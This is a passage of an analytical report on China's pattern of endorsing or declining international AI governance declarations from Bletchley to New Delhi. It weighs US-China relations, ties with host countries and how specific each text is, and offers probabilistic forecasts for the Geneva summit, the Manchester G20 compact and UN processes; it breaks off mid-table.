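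On the day of the talks, the White House announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars and higher duties on semiconductors, batteries and other goods. Anger over economic measures seems a weak explanation for China's absence from the Seoul list a week later, although the dates allow a link to both the tariffs and the bad meeting. The chip controls of October 2023 were at least as provocative and came about as close to a summit, yet China signed at Bletchley.

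Having just held direct talks with the Americans, Chinese officials may also have seen less reason to take on commitments in a wider group. No published evidence supports this explanation for Seoul in particular, though later events make it worth considering.

#### From the second Trump administration to New Delhi

President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. The planned second round of AI talks never reached the agenda, according to Fudan University. An extra 10% American tariff on all Chinese goods took effect on 4 February. China's retaliatory tariffs, on products such as coal and natural gas, took effect on 10 February, the day the summit opened. China endorsed the Paris statement the next day, so bad relations evidently don't stop Beijing from signing.

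China endorsed a text on military AI in The Hague alongside the United States less than two weeks after an American fighter shot down its balloon. This is evidence against the claim that China endorses declarations when relations with Washington are calm. A defender of that claim could treat Paris as a special case, because the United States wasn't going to sign and China would not be cooperating with it, but that reasoning doesn't apply to The Hague.

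Relations had improved considerably by February 2026. Trump and Xi had met in South Korea in October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to remove its export controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the deal included a tariff truce until November 2026. Both leaders expected to meet again in Beijing in the spring.

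The truce helps explain why neither government minded appearing on the New Delhi list with the other. But it was also in effect two weeks earlier at A Coruña, where China did not endorse the declaration, so it is hard to attribute the difference between China's two decisions to the truce.

#### The meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. All three meetings came after China's endorsement in New Delhi, so only the expectation of a meeting could have influenced that decision.

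China and the United States have revived direct contact on AI. After the Washington visit, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

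The year also shows how hard it is to call a period calm. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the May visit, Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite imagery and several refineries over Iranian oil, and the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of stealing frontier AI on an "industrial scale". China's foreign ministry called the accusation "utterly groundless" and told the United States to stop its technological coercion, according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Three weeks later, the two countries' leaders promised to work together.

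November was similar. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The truce now ran until 10 January 2027. Yet CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described new American curbs on AI chips as a threat to the détente. In a month with both friendly and tense events, anyone who already knows how China responded to a summit declaration can find an event that seems to explain it, which is a good reason to distrust explanations built on one or two headlines.

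### Commitments made to Washington directly

China's relationship with the United States may affect which forum Beijing makes a promise in more than whether it makes one. In September 2024, China refused to endorse the REAIM Blueprint, which included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed on a narrower version of that passage.

Something similar may have happened in 2026. Neither government endorsed the A Coruña text, in which the signatories held humans responsible for AI-powered weapons. In a television interview in November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is an American official's summary, and the exact commitment may well be weaker.

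The same could be true of civilian risks. In May, Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Seoul ministers' statement had also covered the danger from such actors.

A direct agreement with Washington gives Beijing the prestige of a joint statement with the American president, and it lets Beijing negotiate the wording and get something in return. If Beijing prefers this route, progress in the bilateral talks could make China less interested in endorsing demanding summit texts. The claim about calm relations predicts the opposite. Two or three episodes are thin evidence for this preference, though, and the civilian one involves talks about a protocol, not a finished agreement.

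### The supply-chain pact of November 2026

A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect AI supply chains. The others were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

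The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative on chips, critical minerals and other things AI depends on. Seven countries signed its founding text in December 2025, criticising "non-market practices" and unfair dumping without naming China, according to The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race*. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories by the following summer. Its June summit also produced the partnership on AI opportunities, and Washington reportedly later wanted to keep that partnership's members out of duplicate initiatives.

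The signatories of the San Francisco text agreed to reduce their dependence on particular suppliers and to respond together to economic coercion. Under the text's broad definitions, sensitive technologies include raw materials and know-how as well as software, and critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The State Department proposed five working groups. But Guancha points out that the text has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China.

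On 16 November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the pact would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump. According to China News Service, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common property of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. About the meeting, which took place three days later, she said only that the two sides were in communication.

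Mao's answer repeated the language of the 2023 Initiative almost exactly. She had used similar terms in June, when she said that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). Because she was repeating stock language, her answer is weak evidence of how much this particular pact worried Beijing.

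State media were blunter. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) called the declaration "bloc-based maneuvering" and argued that excluding China would raise costs and slow development for everyone. It also cited an American think tank's finding that many middle powers are "joining everything" instead of choosing sides.

India joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the AI summit, at an event where US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg spoke of friends and allies facing economic coercion and blackmail, according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The next day, India published the summit declaration with China among its endorsers, so India's move did not lead China to withhold its endorsement. However, Beijing had probably approved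 the text earlier, and withdrawing at that point would have drawn public attention.

The United States designed the pact to reduce reliance on China and was unlikely to invite Beijing, so China's absence is not evidence of resistance. As the reaction to the pact illustrates, Chinese spokespeople and newspapers complain within days when Beijing objects to something Washington has organised. They made no such complaint about either text China refused in Seoul, so those refusals were probably not public signals to Washington, though Chinese diplomats could have delivered a message in private.

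### Why publicity after Paris proves little

Most of the case that China signed in Paris to contrast itself with the United States comes from Chinese newspapers, which set its signature against the American refusal in the days and weeks that followed. This coverage is good evidence of how Beijing used the result, but weak evidence of why China signed.

Such articles do little to show whether China signed in order to show up the United States, because a government that had approved the text for its wording and then seen an opportunity in Washington's response would have published them too. Stronger evidence of signalling would be a Chinese decision, before the signing, to join or to send a more senior envoy only after the American objections became known. The dates of the draft and of Beijing's announcement of the visit point somewhat against signalling.

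The New Delhi summit is another reason to doubt that signalling explains China's choices. The United States signed the declaration there, but the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN still presented the summit as a challenge to Silicon Valley. If Chinese media draw this contrast whether or not Washington signs, its appearance after Paris is weak evidence that China signed there to send Washington a signal.

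Foreign reporters can make a similar mistake with timing. In June 2026, Wang Yi invited all countries to join China's planned AI cooperation organization as the G7 leaders finished discussing access to American models for "trusted partners". The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) called the timing deliberate. It may have been, but Wang was speaking at the release of a white paper on global governance, which officials would have started preparing well before the G7 summit. The article also notes that China first proposed the organization days after the Trump administration published its AI action plan in July 2025, but the conference where China made the proposal had been scheduled months earlier.

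## Do relations with the host explain the choices?

China endorsed a British declaration after years of quarrels with London, and an Indian one while both countries still kept large forces along their disputed border. It did not endorse a Spanish text, although few Western European governments were on better terms with Beijing than Spain's at the time. Good relations with the host are therefore clearly not a requirement for China to sign. China may instead sign when relations with the host are improving, whatever their starting point, because signing is an easy way to help them improve further. This looser explanation is consistent with all three cases.

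The table labels China's relations with the host in both respects for the six summits from Bletchley onward. Another reader might change one or two of these labels, as with the labels for relations with Washington.

| Summit | Relations with the host | Direction beforehand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Poor | Improving | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Poor | Improving, but only since early May | Did not endorse |
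| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Mixed | Improving | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | Good | No clear change | Endorsed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Good | No clear change | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Mixed | Improving | Endorsed |

China endorsed one of the two texts from hosts on good terms with it, one of the two from hosts on mixed terms and one of the two from hosts on poor terms. It also endorsed two of the four texts from hosts whose relations with it were improving. These counts show no link between relations and endorsement, so any evidence that relations mattered has to come from the details of the cases.

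### Britain in 2023

James Cleverly visited Beijing on 30 August 2023, the first British foreign secretary to do so in more than five years. According to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2023), relations had become strained over Hong Kong, Xinjiang, China's support for Russia and Britain's security ties with the United States. Expectations were low, and according to The China Project's *U.K. foreign secretary leaves Beijing empty-handed but relieved* (2023), the visit matched them.

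But the two sides did discuss AI, and The National (2023) reported that they agreed on its opportunities and on the need for global coordination to limit its risks. Three weeks later, Britain announced that it had invited China to the summit, so British diplomats had probably sounded out Beijing first.

This sequence is consistent with China signing to further a thaw in relations with Britain, but equally consistent with Britain badly needing China's signature and writing the declaration to get it. According to Reuters, Sunak told reporters that some people had said Britain would never get an agreement with China, and that they were wrong.

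The improvement also had limits. It may have brought China to the summit, but it did not bring China into the agreement on model testing. In a written answer of October 2023 (UK Parliament, 2023), the government described its China policy as protecting British institutions, aligning with partners and engaging where this served the national interest. Britain's approach at the summit was similar, as it engaged with China on the declaration and aligned with its partners on testing.

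### South Korea in 2024

Relations between Beijing and Seoul had been bad for at least a year. In 2023 President Yoon's remarks on Taiwan and a public statement by the Chinese ambassador led each side to accuse the other of interference, according to Korea specialists Snyder and Byun.

Relations were no better at the start of the new year, according to *New Chapters, Old Dilemmas* (Byun, 2024). In January, South Korea, Japan and the United States criticised China's conduct in the South China Sea, and China's foreign ministry complained of "exclusionary groupings". In March, Yoon ordered a crackdown on illegal Chinese fishing.

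That month Seoul also hosted the Summit for Democracy, an American initiative. Beijing firmly opposed Taiwan's invitation, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea Plays Host to Global Democracy Summit, Rankling China*. Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, still spoke by video in a session called "AI/Digital Technology and Democracy". South Korea's foreign ministry said the summit was not aimed at any country.

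This was probably the spring quarrel most relevant to the AI summit. Two months before the ministers met, South Korea had linked AI with democracy and given Taiwan a platform to discuss it. The leaders' text in May also promoted democratic values. Chinese officials had some reason to see South Korea's AI diplomacy as part of its alignment with Washington, though none is on record as saying so.

#### A week in May

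By then relations had started to improve. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, visited Beijing on 13 and 14 May, the first such visit in more than six years. His Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, spoke of "difficulties and challenges", called for better relations and asked Seoul to handle Taiwan prudently, according to Malay Mail (2024). Cao (2024) was less polite in the state-run China Daily article *China, ROK foreign ministers meet*, blaming Seoul's closeness to the United States for two years of decline and saying people expected Seoul to show sincerity through "concrete actions".

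On 22 May, the day of the AI ministers' session, the Chinese embassy in Seoul condemned a lawmaker from Yoon's party for attending the inauguration of Taiwan's new president. *China and the Two Koreas' Triangular Games* (Byun, 2024) reports that Chinese diplomats in Beijing also raised Taiwan with the South Korean embassy that day. The timing makes it easy to connect China's missing signature with bad relations.

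Four days later, however, Premier Li Qiang was in Seoul. He and Yoon agreed to set up a dialogue between their foreign and defence ministries, resume free-trade talks and revive an investment committee after a 13-year pause. On 27 May they met Japan's prime minister for the first trilateral summit in over four years. If the dispute over Taiwan was too minor to delay the premier's trip, it seems unlikely to have kept China off a list of 27 countries.

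Li's visit may even have made refusing easier. Beijing was about to show goodwill in a much more valuable way, so it didn't need an AI statement for that purpose. But Beijing would still have needed a reason to refuse.

#### Is there a Korean effect?

Relations improved further over the summer. Byun's chronology lists the new security dialogue on 18 June, the first talks on export controls on 11 July and a strategic dialogue between vice-ministers on 24 July. *Outcome of Korea-China Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Cho and Wang welcomed the "active high-level exchanges" since May when they met on 26 July. China still refused to endorse the military Blueprint in September. Neither refusal seems to have done lasting damage, since China gave South Koreans visa-free entry in November and Xi met Yoon that month.

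Still, both of China's refusals in 2024 came in Seoul. China stayed off three of the seven civilian and military texts compared earlier. If those three absences had fallen at random, they would have included both Seoul texts one time in seven, which is not rare enough to prove much. Any effect of the location also can't be separated from the effect of the year, because South Korea hosted all the 2024 summits in both series.

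South Korea wasn't the only host. Britain helped run both meetings and had imposed sanctions over Chinese hacking in March 2024, so tension with London could be the explanation instead. The other co-hosts in September were Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Kenya's president had been in Beijing the week before for China's summit with African leaders. India and Israel also attended the September meeting without signing, and neither had a comparable dispute with Seoul.

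The best evidence against the idea that relations with South Korea explain China's choices is the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea organised it with the Netherlands when Yoon was already president, and China endorsed the result.

### France in 2025

France had laid better diplomatic groundwork with China than any other host. Xi made a state visit in May 2024 for the 60th anniversary of diplomatic relations, and the two sides signed 18 cooperation agreements, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). He and Macron also issued a joint declaration on AI. The full Chinese text, available on the Shanghai news site Kankanews, reads in places like an outline of the statement from Macron's summit nine months later.

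The two presidents wanted AI to serve the public interest, and they wanted cooperation on AI to build on work at the UN. They promised to narrow the digital divide, strengthen developing countries' AI capacity and use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. They discussed AI's effects on work and on linguistic diversity. They also balanced respect for sovereignty with respect for "fundamental rights", which may help explain why Beijing accepted the human rights wording in Paris.

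In point 6, China and France welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, and China said it was willing to join the 2025 summit "and its preparatory work". In return, China invited France to the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. They didn't mention the Seoul summit, then only two weeks away. A bilateral text naturally concentrates on the two countries' own events, so the omission doesn't prove that either was unenthusiastic about Seoul. But China had already offered to help prepare the 2025 summit when it declined to sign in Seoul.

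Through their exchange of invitations, France and China had been promoting each other's events since May 2024, so France did not necessarily add the Shanghai conference to the Paris statement as a late favour. On 7 February 2025, four days before the signing, Chinese spokesman Lin Jian said China hoped to promote the UN's Global Digital Compact through the summit and welcomed countries to the Shanghai conference, CGTN reported. The French draft already included both the compact and the conference.

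Relations were not entirely smooth. France had supported EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars in October 2024, and China had answered with measures against European brandy, nearly all of it French. The brandy dispute was still unresolved when Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing met Macron on 10 February. According to China Daily, Zhang offered to carry out what the two presidents had agreed.

France is the strongest case for the idea that host relations matter. Even there, friendship seems to have influenced China's choice through the declaration's wording, because it gave China an early role in the preparations and phrases that Xi had already approved. It is not known whether China would have signed the same text if a less friendly country had hosted the summit.

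Macron remained on good terms with Beijing. He paid a state visit in December 2025, and the *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) recalled the two presidents' AI declaration. Eleven months later, China was missing from Macron's Paris Call on frontier AI. Either Beijing refused an invitation or Macron didn't invite it. In both cases, good relations weren't enough to get China onto a more demanding text.

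### India in 2026

India's relations with China were the most complicated of any host's. In June 2020, a clash between their armies in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers, the first deaths on the disputed border in 45 years. India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Direct flights between the countries, suspended during the pandemic, did not resume for five years.

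The recovery began on 21 October 2024, when India announced an agreement on patrols in the last contested areas where the two armies had been blocking each other. Two days later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Xi held their first formal talks in five years, in Kazan, Russia. At the end of August 2025, Modi went to Tianjin for a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes both countries. The visit was his first to China in seven years and came days after the United States doubled its tariffs on Indian goods to 50%.

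An Indian official and a Chinese researcher both linked the AI summit to improving relations between their countries. India's consul general in Shanghai, Pratik Mathur, connected China's decision to attend with Modi's trip, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*. Officials familiar with the preparations told NDTV that China fully supported India's efforts on behalf of developing countries. Zhu Rongsheng, a Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times, saw the invitation as a sign that India wanted better relations.

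A more important meeting took place in New Delhi on 10 February, six days before the summit, between China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, and India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri. At this strategic dialogue, they called their countries "cooperative partners instead of rivals", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu and Indian Foreign Secretary* (2026). They also agreed to support each other's turn chairing BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that India was leading in 2026 and China would lead in 2027.

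This gave Beijing a concrete reason to help, because it would want the same courtesy a year later. But the Chinese account doesn't mention the AI summit. The two officials also backed the "central role" of the United Nations on the same date as the nearly final draft, which left the UN out. India evidently did not let its understanding with China decide the wording.

#### What remained in dispute

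The patrol agreement did not settle where the border lies, and both armies kept tens of thousands of soldiers near it. China was still Pakistan's main arms supplier, and Pakistan had used Chinese aircraft and missiles against India in May 2025. Two months later, China began building an enormous dam in Tibet on a river that flows into India. The two governments disagreed about who may choose the next Dalai Lama, and Indian companies depended on Chinese rare earths that Beijing could withhold. Time still described China as India's "strategic adversary" in its report from the summit.

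The summit also touched on the rivalry between India and China over who speaks for developing countries. India had been holding Voice of the Global South summits since January 2023 without inviting China. According to *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026), India was trying in New Delhi to refocus AI governance on access and the inclusion of developing countries, while also deepening its supply-chain partnerships. China makes a very similar appeal for access and inclusion to almost all the same governments.

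The thaw had done little to change this, judging by the membership of China's own AI organisation. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) counted 29 founding members in July, and India does not appear to have been among them. If China signed in New Delhi expecting something in return, India had not provided it five months later.

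India had meanwhile moved closer to the United States. It joined Pax Silica during the summit week, which Nolan took as a sign of warmer relations after a period of friction over Russian oil. DGA Group thought the summit had strengthened India's ambition to be a trusted US partner.

#### A gesture, or a signature that would have come anyway?

China probably would have endorsed the declaration even if its relations with India had not improved. When India hosted the G20 summit in September 2023, more than a year before the patrol agreement, Xi stayed away and sent Premier Li, which many observers took as a snub. China still agreed to the leaders' declaration, which has a passage on using AI responsibly. The comparison is imperfect because the G20 works by consensus, but it shows that Beijing could accept an Indian-led text with some AI content while relations were frozen.

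India co-chaired the Paris summit with France in February 2025, less than four months into the thaw and before Modi had visited Tianjin. China endorsed that declaration too, though France clearly had more influence over the text than India did. So Modi's visit can't have been a condition for China to sign a declaration that India had helped produce.

The New Delhi declaration was undemanding, so good relations may have mattered mostly by making a refusal more awkward. Refusing would have insulted India, the BRICS chair, a few days after Ma promised support.

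Beijing had better ways to show friendship with India than joining a list of 90 countries. It could have sent a vice-premier again, for instance, but it didn't. The thaw in relations better explains why India formally invited China as a partner country than why China endorsed the declaration. According to Indian media cited by Global Times, this was the first such invitation for India's annual AI event.

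### Spain and the limits of goodwill

China did not endorse the text from the third military AI summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, even though the host, Spain, had one of the EU's warmest relationships with Beijing. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had visited China three times between March 2023 and April 2025. King Felipe VI followed in November 2025, less than three months before the summit, on the first state visit by a Spanish monarch in 18 years.

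China's delegation had a fairly junior leader, Li Chijiang, a deputy director-general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The newsletter also summarises an explanation of China's refusal by Jin Liang of Beijing Daily, a state newspaper. Jin argued that principles such as "responsible use" were vague, that the rules could lock in the lead of countries already ahead, and that China needed room to develop its own military AI. None of these reasons concerns Spain, though Jin wasn't speaking for the government.

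China did not endorse the declaration despite its good relations with Spain, so those relations would have been a poor basis for predicting its answer. One case can't show that goodwill never helps. This text concerned a country's own armed forces, and friendship might be enough to change the decision on a less sensitive subject.

### What a host controls

A friendly host often gives a guest a more prominent role, so it is easy to confuse goodwill with the summit's format. In Seoul, the two did not match, as Yoon chaired a leaders' session without China shortly before he was due to receive China's premier. CSIS notes that the exclusion followed Bletchley's invitation list, so it is poor evidence of South Korea's attitude toward China that week.

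The order of the meetings may have mattered as much as who was invited. At Bletchley, the declaration came out before the smaller group discussed testing. In Seoul, the smaller group met first, so the hosts asked China to support work that others had begun.

Hosts also determine whether it is useful for a country to send a senior official. Reuters suggested that protocol might explain why Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui did not appear in public on Bletchley's second day, since he was junior to the other participants. In Paris, Zhang sat with the leaders and spoke at their dinner. If a host excludes China from the leaders' session, Beijing has little reason to send anyone of Zhang's rank, and its delegation's signature brings less prestige.

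China's role in drafting is harder to trace. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, France and India ran a working group on AI governance for seven months before Paris, bringing together 29 states and various companies and organisations. China had told France that it wanted to join the preparations, so it may well have been one of the 29. India let a Chinese expert contribute to one of its groups. Nobody has reported similar Chinese involvement in the Seoul text, but the negotiations were private, so there could have been some.

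A host can also let a government sign a declaration without accepting everything. DGA Group writes that the EU endorsed the New Delhi Declaration while reportedly withholding support for certain projects that it thought duplicated the UN's work. A similar arrangement in Seoul might have let China sign the ministers' statement without joining the plan for thresholds. There is no sign that the hosts offered this or that China asked for it.

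Flattering references in a declaration seem to matter less to China than a part in the preparations. The Paris declaration's mention of the Shanghai conference surely pleased Beijing, but China also endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which contained no such reference.

Summit format fits China's answers at all four civilian summits, while goodwill does not. But this is weak evidence, as it is for thresholds, because only Seoul differs from the rest. Seventeen other countries also had no part in the leaders' session there, yet they signed the ministers' statement. Format does not explain China's answers at the military summits either, since China had a seat in the ministerial-level dialogue in September 2024 and still refused the Blueprint.

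A summit's format also depends partly on what the host wants to achieve. Hosts with demanding plans for frontier AI have a reason to work in a closed group, as Britain did on model testing, and some of those plans can carry over to a later open meeting. If that happened in Seoul, the same decision produced both China's place at the summit and the statement's wording, and a better place alone might not have led China to sign.

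## Can the pattern predict China's next answer?

China endorsed three of the four civilian declarations it could have joined. The simplest forecast uses only that count. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, estimates the chance of another endorsement as (endorsements + 1)/(declarations + 2). The civilian declarations give (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. Including the three REAIM texts, China endorsed four of seven, which lowers the estimate to (4 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 56%.

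The formula assumes that every underlying rate of endorsement was equally likely before the first summit, and that the cases are alike and independent. On those assumptions, the true rate has a 90% chance of lying between 34% and 92% for the civilian texts, and between 29% and 81% for all seven. This record could have come from a government that signs nearly everything or from one that signs about a third of the texts.

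### Why a perfect match is cheap

Like the wording of the four civilian texts, any feature of a summit can match China's answers by chance. A yes-or-no feature decided by a coin toss for each summit matches all four answers one time in 16. With ten such independent features, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%. The chance rises to 74% if the analyst also accepts features that match in reverse, meaning they are absent when China endorses and present when it refuses.

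Seven texts make a coincidental match less likely. A random yes-or-no feature has a one in 128 chance of matching all seven answers, and with ten such features the chance of at least one match is about 8%. But analysts can draw on far more than ten features, including the season, the envoy's rank, the number of signatories and the state of a dozen bilateral disputes. With 50 random features, the chance is back up to 32%.

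Any serious explanation of China's seven answers needs support from outside them, such as Chinese policy documents or a plausible account of what Beijing stood to lose, because an absurd rule can fit all seven just as well. For example, China declined to endorse the texts from places with the letter "o" in their names (Seoul and A Coruña) and endorsed those from places without one (The Hague, Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi).

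### Scoring the rules

The table scores nine rules. The rule about the host covers only six texts, because relations with the Dutch and South Korean hosts of the first REAIM summit are not coded. The rule about the UN covers only the civilian texts.

| Rule | Correct answers | What would count against it next |
|---|---|---|
| China always endorses | 4 of 7 | Any refusal |
| China gives the same answer as the United States | 4 of 7 | Different answers from the two governments |
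| China gives the opposite answer | 3 of 7 | The same answer from both |
| China endorses only when relations with the host are improving | 3 of 6 | Refusing a host during a thaw, or endorsing without one |
| China endorses only texts with UN-centred language | 2 of 4 | Endorsing a text without it, or refusing one that has it |
| China endorses civilian texts and stays off military ones | 5 of 7 | Refusing a civilian text, or endorsing a military one |
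| China endorses any text without a threshold-style commitment | 5 of 7 | Endorsing a text with such a commitment, or refusing one without |
| China endorses general texts and refuses those that turn them into specific undertakings | 7 of 7 | Refusing a general text, or endorsing a specific one |
| China stays off texts from places with an "o" | 7 of 7 | Refusing in Geneva or Manchester |

Unlike the first rule, the two perfect rules came from looking at China's past answers, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would predict new ones. A fairer test is to suppose that someone had devised the rule about general and specific texts in May 2024, after the Seoul ministers' session, and then applied it to the four later texts. It would have been right about all four, whereas "always endorses" would have been right about two. But the rule about the letter "o" would also have been right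 about all four, so passing this test doesn't show that a rule can predict China's next answer.

The score also depends on which declarations are classified as general and which as specific. The A Coruña principles could be called general because they let governments withhold information on grounds of national security. The Seoul ministers' statement could be too, because the ministers only "aimed" to develop proposals. The Paris statement could be called specific because it launched a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an energy observatory. Each of these changes would give the rule one fewer correct answer, and all three together would lower its score to four of seven, the same as for "always endorses".

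Texts outside the seven give the rule mixed support. China agreed to the G20 ministers' general principles in September 2026, as the rule predicts. But it co-sponsored the American UN resolution of March 2024, whose passages on testing and on abandoning some AI systems are more demanding than most of the summit texts China accepted. The rule may need an exception for the UN, though each added exception makes it harder to refute.

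Still, this is the best of the serious rules because it has the highest score, covers both series, and fits the balance of prestige and drawbacks that China faced in Seoul.

### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit will be at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from the Swiss communications office, gives the two priorities as using AI for prosperity "for all" and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Before the summit, a series of events called Road to Geneva will include consultations open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the programme as the Swiss government's delegate.

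Neither BAKOM nor the Federal Council (2026), the Swiss cabinet, promises a declaration. The Council wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the summit. If Switzerland publishes only a chair's summary, China will have nothing to endorse or refuse. If the initiatives each have their own members, China could join some and stay out of others, which would be more informative than a single signature.

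Switzerland's interest in human rights might make it harder for China to endorse the summit's declaration. When Switzerland began its preparations, it named human and fundamental rights as one focus of the summit, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, said AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance among the threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wanted developing countries to take part. The August announcements from BAKOM and the Federal Council don't mention human rights.

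China has accepted general human rights wording twice, so a similar phrase in Geneva shouldn't stop it from endorsing the declaration. A passage on surveillance would be different, because critics could easily apply it to Chinese policing. The four earlier declarations don't show how Beijing would respond to such a passage.

Geneva is a neutral place for China to sign a declaration. The Swiss president called it the "epicentre of multilateralism" when he announced the summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the sixth summit in 2028, but even six summits would be very few cases.

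### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a firmer text. It will chair the G20 in 2027 and host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes they will agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four "guardrails":

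- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public, through science and medicine for instance, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Beijing could easily accept the first, because it resembles a principle in China's own Initiative, and the last, because it is mostly about benefits. Its response to the second would depend on who receives the reports. The third is the hardest to accept because it returns to the question of outside evaluation raised in Seoul. Burnham is offering other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. China might be happy to learn about the institute's methods without wanting to admit its inspectors.

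The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarising an analysis by Politico, reports that Britain's first task as chair will be to win consensus on such technical standards for advanced AI. These standards may be the earliest sign of how demanding the compact will be. They would in effect be a general text if they set a common vocabulary for incidents, but a threshold if they set a common test with a pass mark.

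China may never have to object. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. If Washington keeps to that position, American negotiators could remove the parts of a declaration that trouble Beijing, and China's agreement to the rest would be about as informative as its signature in New Delhi. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker.

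If all the G20 leaders endorse a compact, China will have agreed to it by definition, so it will be more useful to ask which of the four guardrails survived. If consensus fails, Britain could collect signatures from a smaller group. Enikos already uses the phrase "coalition of the willing" in its headline. China's absence from such a group might be no more significant than its absence from the testing agreement at Bletchley.

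### A framework through the United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 by calling for a global system to govern AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. The General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, to be held in New York in May 2027 alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact.

China is very likely to support a framework that comes out of this process. The UN is its preferred venue, and governments put capacity-building first in the consultations before the July session, while most other groups put safety first. Support would also commit China to little. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the session's plan to link existing initiatives cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. It describes shared terms, comparable risk categories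 and compatible incident reports as more promising. These are technical matters, but a threshold also needs agreed risk categories, so China could end up helping to lay the groundwork for one.

China's response to a demanding UN text would distinguish the rule about general texts from the rule about UN-centred language, because the first predicts refusal and the second predicts support. Both rules predict that China would vote for a general UN framework, so that vote would not help us choose between them.

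### Conditional forecasts

China endorsed all four texts coded as general and none of the three coded as specific. From these counts, Laplace's formula gives an 83% chance that China will endorse the next general text and a 20% chance that it will endorse the next specific one. Both figures are too extreme, because the texts were coded with China's answers already known. The estimates below adjust them by judgement, and assume that the text is civilian and comes from a summit with a list of endorsers.

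| Kind of text | Chance that China endorses | Main reason |
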